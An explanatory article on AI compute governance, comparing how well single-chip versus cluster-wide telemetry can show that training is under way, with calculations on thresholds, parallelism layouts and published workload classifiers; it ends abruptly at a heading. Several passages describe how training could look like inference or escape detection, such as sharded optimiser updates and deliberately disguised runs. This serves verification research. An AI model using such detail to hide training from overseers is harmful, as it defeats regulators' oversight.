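# Why telemetry from one AI chip is weaker evidence of training than telemetry from a whole cluster

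## What do chips and clusters report, and what is a verifier trying to establish?

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, or chips for short, which are processors specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training an advanced model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some governments impose legal duties on developers based on how much computation they use for it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators rely on developers to report such figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the US or the UK.

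Telemetry is one candidate for such a check. It consists of measurements of what hardware is doing, such as its power draw, memory use, utilisation and traffic, and excludes the code and data. This exclusion matters to the operator, the party that runs the chips, because code and data are trade secrets. The verifier, the party that checks what the chips are doing, therefore has to infer the workload from the measurements. Single-chip telemetry consists of readings from one accelerator, which the verifier interprets without reference to any other. Cluster-level telemetry covers many accelerators together, including their relative timing and which ones communicate with each other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the classification of computing workloads among the unsolved problems.

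### What training and inference do to a chip

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that software combines with input text through many layers of matrix multiplication. The software first splits the text into tokens, each about the length of a short word. Training repeats a cycle called the training step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token, and the software scores the predictions against the real text. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimiser update then uses the gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step starts from the new weights. When a batch is too large to process at once, engineers split it into microbatches,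 run both passes on each, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end.

For a model with P weights, the forward pass takes about 2P operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about 4P because it computes gradients for each layer's weights and also for the layer's inputs, which it then uses to compute gradients for the layer before. The total of 6P per token is the standard estimate of training work, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to calculate how fully a training job occupies its chips.

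Real training steps depart from this outline. To save memory, engineers often discard some of the forward pass's intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 519 billion weights, describes doing this for selected parts of each layer. The optimiser update varies too. With AdamW, the usual method, the chip keeps two running averages for each weight and spends most of the update reading and writing memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training most of the model with Muon, which puts each gradient matrix through ten rounds of matrix multiplication before updating the weights. A verifier who looks for a memory-heavy period at the end of each step would have to look for a different pattern when Muon is used.

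Inference means using a model whose weights stay fixed, and it has two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together in one large pass, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it generates tokens one at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. By the *Guide*'s figures, decode for a single user performs about one operation per byte fetched. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, could perform roughly 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch that byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. Operators use more of that capacity by serving many users at once. Prefill is a forward pass, which training also performs, and this is one reason some training work is hard to tell from inference on a single chip.

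### What the hardware makes readable

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, catalogued what the owner of a data centre can observe without opening a customer's code or data, drawing partly on interviews with six commercial providers. Ansari adds the counters that NVIDIA already builds into the H100. Sorted by level, the readings look like this:

| Level | Available readings | What one reading covers |
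|---|---|---|
| Chip | Operations and instructions, use of the arithmetic cores, memory traffic, power | One chip |
| Server | Traffic on the fast links between chips, such as NVIDIA's NVLink | Usually four or eight chips |
| Network cards and switches | Volume, timing, source and destination of data moving between servers | All servers whose traffic passes that point |
| Rack and facility | Electricity use | Anything from a handful of chips to a whole building |

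Providers already collect data on network traffic and power draw to maintain their machines, according to Heim and colleagues. Some also read chip counters, but this is difficult when a customer rents the bare machine and controls all the software on it. Ansari notes that engineers designed the counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, so an operator with a motive might alter the readings.

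Facility meters, by contrast, are hard to hide from but very coarse. Ansari points out that power alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study that measures how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm.

Training changes a model's weights and inference does not, so a verifier who could watch the memory holding the weights would have a nearly direct test of whether a chip is training. Heim and colleagues include this measurement in their catalogue but rate it as not currently possible, and all the other measurements they list are indirect.

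A monitoring system can collect many metrics and still miss useful ones. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) draws on 751 metrics from a production cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips, where five organisations shared one monitoring system. The system did not record the speed of each training step, and operators discovered slow servers only when they noticed one session running more slowly than another.

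### Two questions that sound alike

A verifier can ask whether a particular chip is doing training work (the chip question) or whether a training run above a regulated size is under way (the run question). These are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ in both directions. If a university group adjusts a small model on eight chips, all eight are doing training work, but the run is below the regulated size. In a large run, some chips may never train. *Miles v0.1* (2026) documents a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Of the run's 64 chips, 32 only generate text for the other 32 to train on.

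The size that most discussions have in mind is 10²⁶ operations. It comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that amount. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and real jobs achieve only a fraction of the peak, the utilisation. At 34% utilisation, the time one H100 needs for 10²⁶ operations is

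10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 3.0 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 9,400 years. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 38,000 of them.

Heim and colleagues give a higher number, around 60,000 H100s for the same 90 days at the same 34% utilisation. They do not state the peak speed they assumed, but their figure implies about 630 TFLOP/s per chip. With a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 60,000 chips would need only 22% utilisation to reach the total in 90 days. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts utilisation in frontier training at 40% to 70%, which would lower the number to between about 19,000 and 33,000 H100s at the same peak.

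Newer chips further reduce the number needed to reach the threshold. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports running a model with two trillion weights at 13.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 12,288 GB300 chips. At that rate, the cluster would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 89 days. One GB300 working at its share of that rate would need about 3,000 years, so even a newer chip could not come near the threshold alone in its working life.

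The executive order also set a hardware rule explicitly for groups of chips. It required reports on any cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. By the peak figure above, that is about 101,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 34 days at 34% utilisation. The 38,000 chips that need 90 days would have fallen below the cluster threshold, though they could still carry out a reportable run. Heim and colleagues accepted that the rule would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

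President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the order's 10²⁶, remains law. About 3,800 H100s at 34% utilization would reach it in 90 days, as would roughly 1,200 GB300s at the rate that Fan and colleagues measured. Ansari reports that other researchers have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶.

The total operations of all the chips in a building give only an upper limit on the size of any one training run. Heim and colleagues separate workload classification, which establishes what kind of work the chips are doing, from compute accounting, which establishes how much. In their example, a set of servers could spend the same hours on one training run, on several small ones or on serving a finished model. The total would be the same in each case, and the verifier still would not know which chips were working on the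 same model. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that knowing which accelerators connect to one another helps to check a developer's claims about a training run.

### How engineers divide a run

Developers would have to split a large model across chips to fit it in memory, even if speed didn't matter. The *Guide* gives a rule of thumb of about eight bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser state together. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs about 3.2 terabytes, the combined memory of about forty 80-gigabyte H100s, plus space for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

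Data parallelism splits each batch of text among replicas, each of which is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model. Once per step, the replicas sum their gradients in a collective operation, a communication step in which a group of chips all take part. Every replica then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical. If the replicas stopped exchanging gradients, they would diverge into separate models.

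Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across chips, so each chip computes a slice of every layer. The chips must combine their partial results in each layer for each microbatch, which puts a heavy, nearly constant load on the links between them. Engineers therefore tend to use tensor parallelism only among chips that share a very fast connection. In Lablup's cluster, NVLink carries 1.8 terabytes per second for each chip (both directions combined), while a network port carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction.

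Pipeline parallelism assigns groups of consecutive layers to different chips. Each group, together with the chip or chips that hold it, is a pipeline stage. Neighbouring stages pass intermediate results forward and gradients backward, as *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes, and exchange little else. Chips wait at the beginning and end of each step, while the pipeline fills and drains. In a simple schedule with P stages and M microbatches, each chip is idle for (P − 1) ÷ (P + M − 1) of the time, or 20% with four stages and twelve microbatches.

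Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, and skips the rest. SK Telecom's model has 192 experts in a layer and uses eight per token, plus one that handles every token. An expert shard is the expert or experts that a single chip holds. DeepSeek divides the work in such a layer into a dispatch, which carries tokens to the chips with the right experts, two rounds of computation, and a combine, which carries the results back. DeepSeek overlaps these stages so that communication and computation run at the same time, and a chip that does this shows fewer of the pauses that might otherwise separate the stages.

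In ordinary data parallelism, every replica keeps a complete copy of the optimiser state. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) gives this as the default in PyTorch, a standard training library. Developers of large models avoid the duplication by sharding the state, so that each chip keeps a slice, updates only the corresponding weights and sends the results to the other replicas. Some also shard the weights and gather them just before each use. Sharding therefore splits the optimiser update, the one part of the cycle with no counterpart in inference, into small pieces across the whole cluster.

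### Llama 3 405B, chip by chip

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a complete layout for a run on 16,384 H100s. The model has 405 billion weights and no experts. Meta split each layer across eight chips, the number in one server, and arranged the layers in 16 pipeline stages. Each replica therefore used 8 × 16 = 128 chips, and 128 replicas ran in parallel. Each replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so all 128 together processed about 16.8 million tokens per step, which Meta rounds to 16 million.

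Meta does not state how long a step took, but we can estimate it from the other figures. At 6P operations per token, a step requires 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. The chips averaged 400 TFLOP/s each, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second together, so each step took roughly 6 seconds. The rate at which training steps repeat is the run's cadence, and it can appear as a regular rise and fall in power or traffic.

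The cadence varied. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips and 64 replicas for the same batch, for which the arithmetic gives 11.6 seconds. Late in training, when the model learned to handle long documents, Meta added context parallelism, which splits a single text across chips. This increased the size of each replica to 2,048 chips and left only eight replicas.

The layout dates from 2024. SK Telecom published a comparable one in January 2026, for a smaller run with a different design:

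| | Llama 3 405B | A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16,384 H100 | 1,536 H200 |
| Weights | 405 billion, all used for every token | 519 billion, 33 billion used per token |
| Tensor parallelism | 8-way | None |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16 |
| Expert parallelism | None | 8-way |
| Chips per full copy of the model | 128 | 128 |
| Tokens per step | About 16 million | About 75 million |
| Time per step (calculated) | About 6 seconds | 30 to 50 seconds |

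The range for A.X K1 comes from two calculations. SK Telecom's speed per chip, measured on a smaller test cluster, implies about 32 seconds per step. Dividing the 73 days of training by the approximate number of steps gives nearly 50 seconds, which includes interruptions and the slower long-document stages. The two documented runs differ by a factor of five or more, so a verifier cannot assume a standard time per step.

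In Meta's layout, each chip held 1/128 of the weights, about 3.2 billion. Because Meta also sharded the optimiser state across the replicas, each chip updated only about 25 million weights per step. If the update reads and writes 30 bytes per weight, it takes about a quarter of a millisecond at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, and it happens once every 6 seconds.

The network was also tiered. Meta's cluster grouped its chips into pods of 3,072, so the run had to span at least six pods, and a verifier who saw only the traffic within one pod would have seen less than a fifth of the run. Meta notes that the failure of one GPU could still force the entire job to restart.

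### Evidence as a ratio

The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable that reading is if training is under way than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the verifier's odds unchanged, while a ratio of 20 turns even odds into 20 to 1 in favour of training.

The run question needs a different pair of hypotheses. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold. A second operator with the same 16,384 chips could train sixteen unrelated models for the same length of time, each on eight replicas that use Meta's 128-chip arrangement. Each model would receive about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A chip in either cluster would run the same layers on the same amount of text at almost the same pace.

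A chip would exchange almost as much gradient traffic in one of sixteen small training runs as in a single large one. In the formula that Fan and colleagues give for a standard gradient sum, the volume each chip exchanges is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of replicas. That factor is 0.875 for eight replicas and 0.992 for 128, so sixteen times as many replicas add about 13% to a chip's traffic. The chip in the smaller run would also hold a few gigabytes more optimiser state, because fewer replicas share it. A verifier who does not already know the model and its layout could not infer the size of the run from either difference, since a small change in the model or layout could produce the same reading. A single chip's telemetry might therefore give a high likelihood ratio for training against inference, but one close to 1 for a single large run against sixteen small ones.

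## Which training work looks like inference on a single chip?

Training and inference consist mostly of the same arithmetic. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass contains two, each with the same number of operations, according to *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024). A chip runs all three on the same arithmetic units, so its counters record the backward pass largely as more of the same work. A verifier with readings from only one chip has to look for smaller differences, whose size depends on the chip's role in the training run.

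Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that classifying chips' workloads from outside measurements such as power would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state wanted to defeat the check. It is partly difficult even when nobody is hiding anything, because the pipeline stages, expert shards and large forward passes used in training have close counterparts in ordinary serving.

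### Operations per byte

A chip's speed is limited by its arithmetic units and by how fast its memory supplies data. To find which limit applies to a program, the roofline model divides the operations the program performs by the bytes it moves to and from memory. The result, called arithmetic intensity, is compared with the chip's ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that ratio is 989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A program with an intensity below the ratio is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

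Suppose a chip multiplies B tokens by a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and each weight takes two bytes. At two operations per weight for each token, that makes 2Bmn operations. The chip fetches the matrix once, which takes 2mn bytes. The intensity is therefore

2Bmn ÷ 2mn = B operations per byte,

and an H100 becomes compute-bound when it processes about 300 tokens together.

| Tokens processed together | Highest possible share of H100 peak speed | Example |
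|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | Decode for one user |
| 32 | 11% | Decode for 32 users |
| 128 | 43% | Decode for 128 users |
| 295 | 100% | Prefill of a one-page prompt |
| 8,192 | 100% | One training sequence of Llama 3 405B, or prefill of a long document |

This leaves out the tokens' own data, which the chip also has to read and write. Including it makes the intensity B ÷ (1 + B/m + B/n). For 8,192 tokens and a square matrix 8,192 wide, that is about 2,700, still nine times the H100's ratio. Storing each weight in one byte barely changes the crossing point, because it doubles the operations per byte, and the H100's peak speed also about doubles in 8-bit arithmetic.

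The crossover point varies by chip. The specifications in *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, imply a ratio of about 240 for Google's TPU v5e and only about 6 for the Cerebras CS-3, a wafer-sized chip with very fast on-chip memory. Even decode for a handful of users could be compute-bound on the Cerebras chip.

Ordinary counters are enough to place a chip on the roofline. Cankur, Austin and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* for 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with NVIDIA A100 chips. They multiplied the fraction of time that the arithmetic units and the memory were each active by their respective peak rates. The same calculation would separate training from decode that serves a few users, but it would put training and prefill on the same side of the line.

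Rahman and Tajdari (2026) designed the classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* with this limit in mind. Some of its features, such as average power and utilisation, identify chips in a "training-like operating region". Others describe how the readings vary over time, to distinguish workloads within that region.

### A pipeline stage

In Meta's Llama 3 405B training run, each chip received the previous stage's intermediate results (activations), multiplied them by its share of the weights and passed the results on. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) describes pipelined serving in almost the same way, with each GPU handling a subset of the layers and microbatches moving from one stage to the next. Meta also served the finished 405B model as a two-stage pipeline across two servers.

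When microbatches are large, a chip's power is high in both training and inference. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured power and traffic on each GPU while training models of 30 to 175 billion weights on clusters of up to 64 chips. On the study's H200 cluster, inference drew less power on average than training, but its peaks stayed high. Average power is therefore more useful than peak power for telling the two apart, though it also depends on how engineers divide the model across chips. Layouts that relied heavily on tensor parallelism drew less power, while deep pipelines raised the peaks. A verifier who doesn't know the layout can't say what average to expect from training.

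Memory use is also weak evidence of training. During training, a stage keeps the activations from each forward pass until the backward pass needs them. A serving chip fills its memory with the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that decode doesn't have to recompute them. In an example from *TD-Pipe* (2025), the cache for a 30-billion-weight Llama model takes 1.52 megabytes per token, so 400 requests averaging 300 tokens need about 178 gigabytes, more than one H200 holds. Activations are stored and freed with each microbatch, while a cache grows until its answer is complete. But training and serving software often reserves most of the memory at the start and reuses it internally, which keeps the "memory used" counter flat. Recomputing activations during the backward pass leaves even less to observe.

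A simple traffic counter can miss a real difference between training and serving. In training, a middle stage of the pipeline exchanges equal amounts of data with both neighbours, because activations flow forward and gradients of the same size flow back. In serving, it receives activations from one neighbour and sends activations to the other. Total incoming and outgoing traffic balance in both cases, so the verifier can detect the gradients only by measuring the traffic with each neighbour separately. The difference is easier to see at the ends of the pipeline. In serving, the first stage sends out activations and gets back little more than finished tokens, whereas in training it gets back as much as it sends. In a two-stage serving pipeline such as Meta's, every chip is in an end stage.

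The backward pass should also create a regular pattern in the telemetry as it alternates with the forward pass. With Meta's layout, each chip performs 2 × 3.2 billion × 8,192 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹³ operations in a forward pass over one 8,192-token sequence. At 400 TFLOP/s, the forward pass takes about 0.13 seconds and the backward pass about 0.26. Rahman and Tajdari sampled their counters once per second, which is too slow to follow this alternation, but a faster sensor could.

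Efficient schedules make this rhythm harder to detect. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* splits the backward pass in two, because earlier stages are waiting only for the gradients of the activations. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that a chip can postpone the weight gradients and compute them when it would otherwise be idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes DualPipe, the schedule used for V3, which overlaps forward and backward work from different microbatches. As a schedule fills more of the idle time, the chip runs more steadily and its readings reveal less about which pass it is performing.

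Training also writes more to memory than inference does. Meta accumulated weight gradients across microbatches in 4-byte numbers, so for each microbatch a chip read and rewrote a running total for 3.2 billion weights. That is about 25 gigabytes of traffic, or 7.5 milliseconds at full bandwidth. If each of the 16 sequences in a step is its own microbatch, the traffic takes 0.12 seconds per step, about 2% of the step's duration. Inference has no counterpart of this size, but the memory counter that Cankur and colleagues used combines reads and writes, so an extra 2% would be hard to notice.

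Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator cannot remove the difference in energy use between training and inference, because training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same tokens. But a verifier can use this difference only if it knows how many tokens the chip processed, and the counters don't record that. At 400 TFLOP/s, a chip with 3.2 billion weights could train on about 21,000 tokens per second or run forward passes on about 63,000, and it could draw about the same power in both cases. Power did help Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, as one would expect when many of the inference examples involve decode.

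### An expert shard

In both training and serving, an expert shard receives tokens from many other chips and returns results. Some of the software is also the same. DeepSeek's DeepEP library handles the dispatch and combine steps for both, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, with the experts of each layer spread over 64 of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes serving the same model with groups of 32 chips for prefill and groups of 144 for decode. Each decode chip holds two routed experts, which the router chooses among, plus one expert that processes every token. The 144 chips therefore hold 288 routed experts, of which 32 are duplicates, leaving 256 distinct ones per layer. In training, each of the 64 chips would hold four. A verifier could infer little from the difference between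 two experts and four, because an operator can choose other group sizes for both training and inference.

Sparse routing also lowers a chip's arithmetic intensity, since each expert multiplies only the tokens sent to it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* notes that this happens even before engineers spread the experts across chips. In SK Telecom's model, which uses eight of 192 routed experts per token, an average expert receives one token in 24. An H100 needs about 295 tokens per expert to become compute-bound on that expert's weights, so the group has to process about 295 × 24 ≈ 7,100 tokens together. A few long training sequences provide that many tokens, and so does decoding for about 7,100 simultaneous users, a plausible load for a large service. With fewer tokens, the expert's multiplications are memory-bound whether the chip is training or serving.

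Communication also weakens the link between training and busy arithmetic units. Go and colleagues found that dense models spent more than half of their measured running time on computation, while communication dominated in mixture-of-experts models. A chip training an expert shard can therefore show heavy traffic and only moderate arithmetic activity, which a verifier might easily mistake for inference.

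The load on a chip also varies with routing, because some experts receive more tokens than others and the balance shifts with the text. That text comes from users' requests in serving and from the batch in training, but a chip's counters record only that more or fewer tokens arrived. A lack of pauses doesn't help to distinguish the two either, because DeepSeek overlaps communication with computation in both.

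As with a pipeline stage, the backward pass is the main remaining sign of training. Gradients travel the same routes as the tokens, so training needs four exchanges per layer and microbatch, while serving needs two. The extra exchanges go to the same chips and carry similar amounts of data, so a verifier who doesn't know the number of layers and tokens could mistake the traffic for that of a serving chip handling twice as many requests. Decode for a modest number of users is easier to rule out because it moves much less data at a time.

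### Large forward passes

Prefill, bulk scoring and embedding consist of forward passes over many tokens. In bulk scoring, a model rates or filters a large collection of text. Embedding turns documents into lists of numbers that a search system can compare. All three can keep the arithmetic units as busy as training does, because a batch of several thousand tokens is far beyond the crossing point at which the H100's limit shifts from memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed.

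Power measurements bear this out, with large differences between chips. *The xPU-athalon* measured the following during inference with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, as a share of each chip's rated power:

| Chip | Idle | Decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% | 75–100% |
| AMD MI300 | 20% | 80% | 75–100% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% | 75–100% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

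On NVIDIA's chips, decode draws clearly less power than prefill. *AIMeter* (2025) likewise found that prefill with a 7-billion-parameter model peaked nearly 90 watts above decode. A power threshold that works on these chips could fail on AMD's or SambaNova's chips, where the gap is smaller, and would be useless on the Cerebras chip.

In ordinary serving, the remaining difference is duration. *The Cost of Context* (2026) points out that prefill draws high power but finishes quickly. The longer decode phase follows. Serving software also combines new prompts with answers in progress, so a chip's power reflects the mixture, according to *From Servers to Sites* (2026). A chip that handles both phases for a fluctuating number of users will usually look different from one in a steady training run.

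This difference shrinks when the operator runs prefill and decode on separate chips. DeepSeek's prefill chips, for example, do no decoding, and with enough demand they can process one prompt after another all day. Bulk scoring and embedding don't depend on when users are active. An operator can queue millions of documents in batches of equal size, so that each takes about the same time. If the chip pauses briefly to load the next batch, its power rises and falls at regular intervals, much as it does in training.

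Scoring still differs from training in having no backward pass, gradient traffic or optimiser update. But a model small enough for one chip needs little network traffic for either scoring or training, so the traffic reading does not help tell them apart. Published classifiers disagree about prefill. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that one classifier labelled every prefill recording as training, while another labelled only 2.4% of them as training.

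Diffusion models, which generate images and video by repeatedly removing noise, can also produce such readings. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that their noise-removal stage drew close to the chip's rated power, well above the typical draw of language-model serving. A verifier who treats sustained high power as a sign of training could therefore mistake an image-generation service for a training run.

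The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* describes KempnerPulse, a dashboard that sorts GPUs into twelve workload categories, one of which covers both training and large-scale inference. The dashboard labels a chip "tensor-heavy compute" when its tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are active at least 50% of the time and its main processing blocks at least 60%. The documentation explains this label as "DL training or large-scale inference at peak tensor throughput", where DL stands for deep learning. A shared label is reasonable for a tool designed to show whether users are wasting their chips, since both workloads use them well, but a verifier cannot use it to tell which of the two a chip is running.

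KempnerPulse might put some frontier training one category lower, under "tensor compute". When Meta trained one of the largest models of its time, its chips averaged about 40% of their peak speed, which would have put them in that category if their tensor-core activity was similar. A well-tuned prefill server could score higher than those chips.

Dense linear algebra is the extreme case, because a program that multiplies large matrices for any purpose can match training's levels of arithmetic activity, memory traffic and power. Tensor-core activity is not specific to AI either. On Perlmutter, 18% of jobs used both tensor cores and the double-precision units common in scientific computing, although Cankur and colleagues counted a unit as used at an average activity of as little as half a percent.

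Steady multiplication has no training steps, so timing can help rule it out. Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled recordings from one H200, and it raised no alarm during nearly an hour of non-AI work that included dense multiplication. But regular timing can also have causes other than training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested three detection rules on power traces from five workloads that were not training, and all five scored as training. They included a power controller that oscillated every 2.5 seconds and inference with requests arriving in regular waves.

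### The optimiser update in a sharded run

When one chip holds a whole model, the optimiser update is a strong clue that the chip is training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the electric current of a single H200 running models of 4 to 21 billion weights. The update distinguished training more than any other feature they found. They attribute this to memory bandwidth, which probably limits the update and makes it quieter than the passes before and after it. Every training recording they used contained at least one complete update.

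In a large run, sharding makes the update far shorter. With AdamW, a chip typically reads the gradient, a precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. It then writes back the weight and the averages, plus a 2-byte copy of the weight for the next forward pass. The total memory traffic is 16 + 12 + 2 = 30 bytes per weight.

In the 405B layout, a chip that updated all of its 3.2 billion weights would move 95 gigabytes, which takes about 28 milliseconds at 3,350 gigabytes per second. Sharding cuts this to about 0.2 milliseconds, as calculated earlier. Both times are estimates from Meta's published layout, not measurements. An instantaneous power reading at a random moment would fall within the unsharded update about once in 220 tries, and within the sharded one about once in 28,000.

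The smallest model that Gargiulo and Kulp tested had 4 billion weights. At the same assumed 30 bytes per weight, updating a model of that size on one H200 would take about 25 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long as the sharded update in the much larger run. Their result is good evidence for small models on single chips, but the signal they rely on does not grow with the size of the run.

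A fast sensor might still catch a sharded update. Kimpson's probe took about 200,000 samples per second, or around 45 during a 0.2-millisecond update. But part of the analysis averages the signal over 2-millisecond frames, and the update would fill only a tenth of one frame. It is not known whether the update would stand out from the ordinary fluctuations of a chip in a large run.

The estimated update time also depends on how the run is divided across chips. SK Telecom's run had 12 replicas of 128 chips. If it sharded the optimiser state across all 12, each chip's update would take about 2 milliseconds, ten times as long as in Meta's run. For DeepSeek-V3, 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism account for 1,024 of the 2,048 chips, which leaves two copies of each expert shard. Splitting the optimiser state between two copies only halves the update time for an expert's weights. A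 chip holding an expert shard may therefore show a longer update than a chip training a dense model with many replicas, even though it is easily confused with a serving chip in other respects.

Even when the verifier can see an update, the model may not be learning. Kimpson recorded a run that carried out the training computation but discarded every update. A detector fitted only to idle and inference recordings flagged this run just as it flagged real training.

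With sharding, the chips also exchange data twice around each update, summing gradients before it and distributing new weights after it. These exchanges may be easier to see than the update. In Meta's run, the gradients on one chip took about 12.7 gigabytes in 4-byte numbers, and the new weights would take 6.3 gigabytes in 2-byte numbers. Over a network port that carries 50 gigabytes per second, the two exchanges would take around 0.4 seconds if nothing else happened at the same time. That is 6% of the step and more than a thousand times as long as the update.

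The visible pause is probably shorter, because Meta overlaps much of this communication with computation. Go and colleagues describe how such overlap replaces one large transfer with many small ones. When chips do have to wait, their power draw falls, and Meta reports such drops during collective operations. But a dip of a few tenths of a second on a single chip has many possible causes. A chip serving a model also waits when requests run out or when another chip in its group is late, and its power reading would look much the same.

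## How well do single-chip classifiers perform in tests?

Classifiers that read one chip at a time scored 97% to 98% in tests published in 2026, even though training and inference can look alike on a chip. These results are the strongest evidence that telemetry from a single chip can reveal a good deal. However, the tests covered whole models on one chip or one server, so it is unclear how well the classifiers would score on the parts of a frontier run.

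*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software could identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was running from one minute of a single chip's readings. The data came from 3,430 labelled jobs on a research cluster with two NVIDIA V100 chips per server. Using seven kinds of reading, including power, temperature and memory use, the best classifier was right 93% of the time on data from the middle of a job, but only 82% of the time on the first minute, when many jobs are still loading data. Every job was a training job, so the study did not test whether a chip's readings can separate training from inference.

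### Built-in counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters once per second during 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The counters, which NVIDIA's management software can read on its recent GPUs, cover processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. Of the runs, 867 were training (about half of them deliberately disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

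Rahman and Tajdari's software cut the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers, such as average power, how much it varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then classified each window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the window. They fitted the forest to four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested every run.

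The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and mislabelled 3.06% of the others as training. On workloads like those in the test, a verdict of "training" therefore has a likelihood ratio of

98.9 ÷ 3.06 ≈ 32.

That is substantial evidence about one chip, although a 3% false-positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large fleet.

No single reading explains the forest's result. In a separate experiment on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training configurations had an arithmetic intensity within the range that training covered. Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, but it reached only 89.8%. The forest did better because it could use combinations of features.

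The 98.2% figure comes mostly from new runs of workloads the classifier had already seen, since each workload appears in about nine runs on average. For undisguised work, the classifier made no errors on such runs. When Rahman and Tajdari held out entire workloads, accuracy was 97.6%. That figure is more useful to a verifier, who will often encounter software that nobody recorded in advance.

New hardware reduced accuracy less. Classifiers fitted to eight GPU models and tested on a ninth scored 100% for eight of the nine models and above 99% for the other, the B200. They had to be fitted to varied hardware, though, because classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

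Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows. At one reading per second, such a window holds only five values per counter, too few to show a regular cycle of training steps. The classifier must rely mainly on the level of the readings and how they vary from second to second. One advantage is that it does not need to catch a brief optimiser update. But levels also depend on how engineers divide a model across chips, and they may divide it very differently in a large run than in the test runs.

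### A current probe

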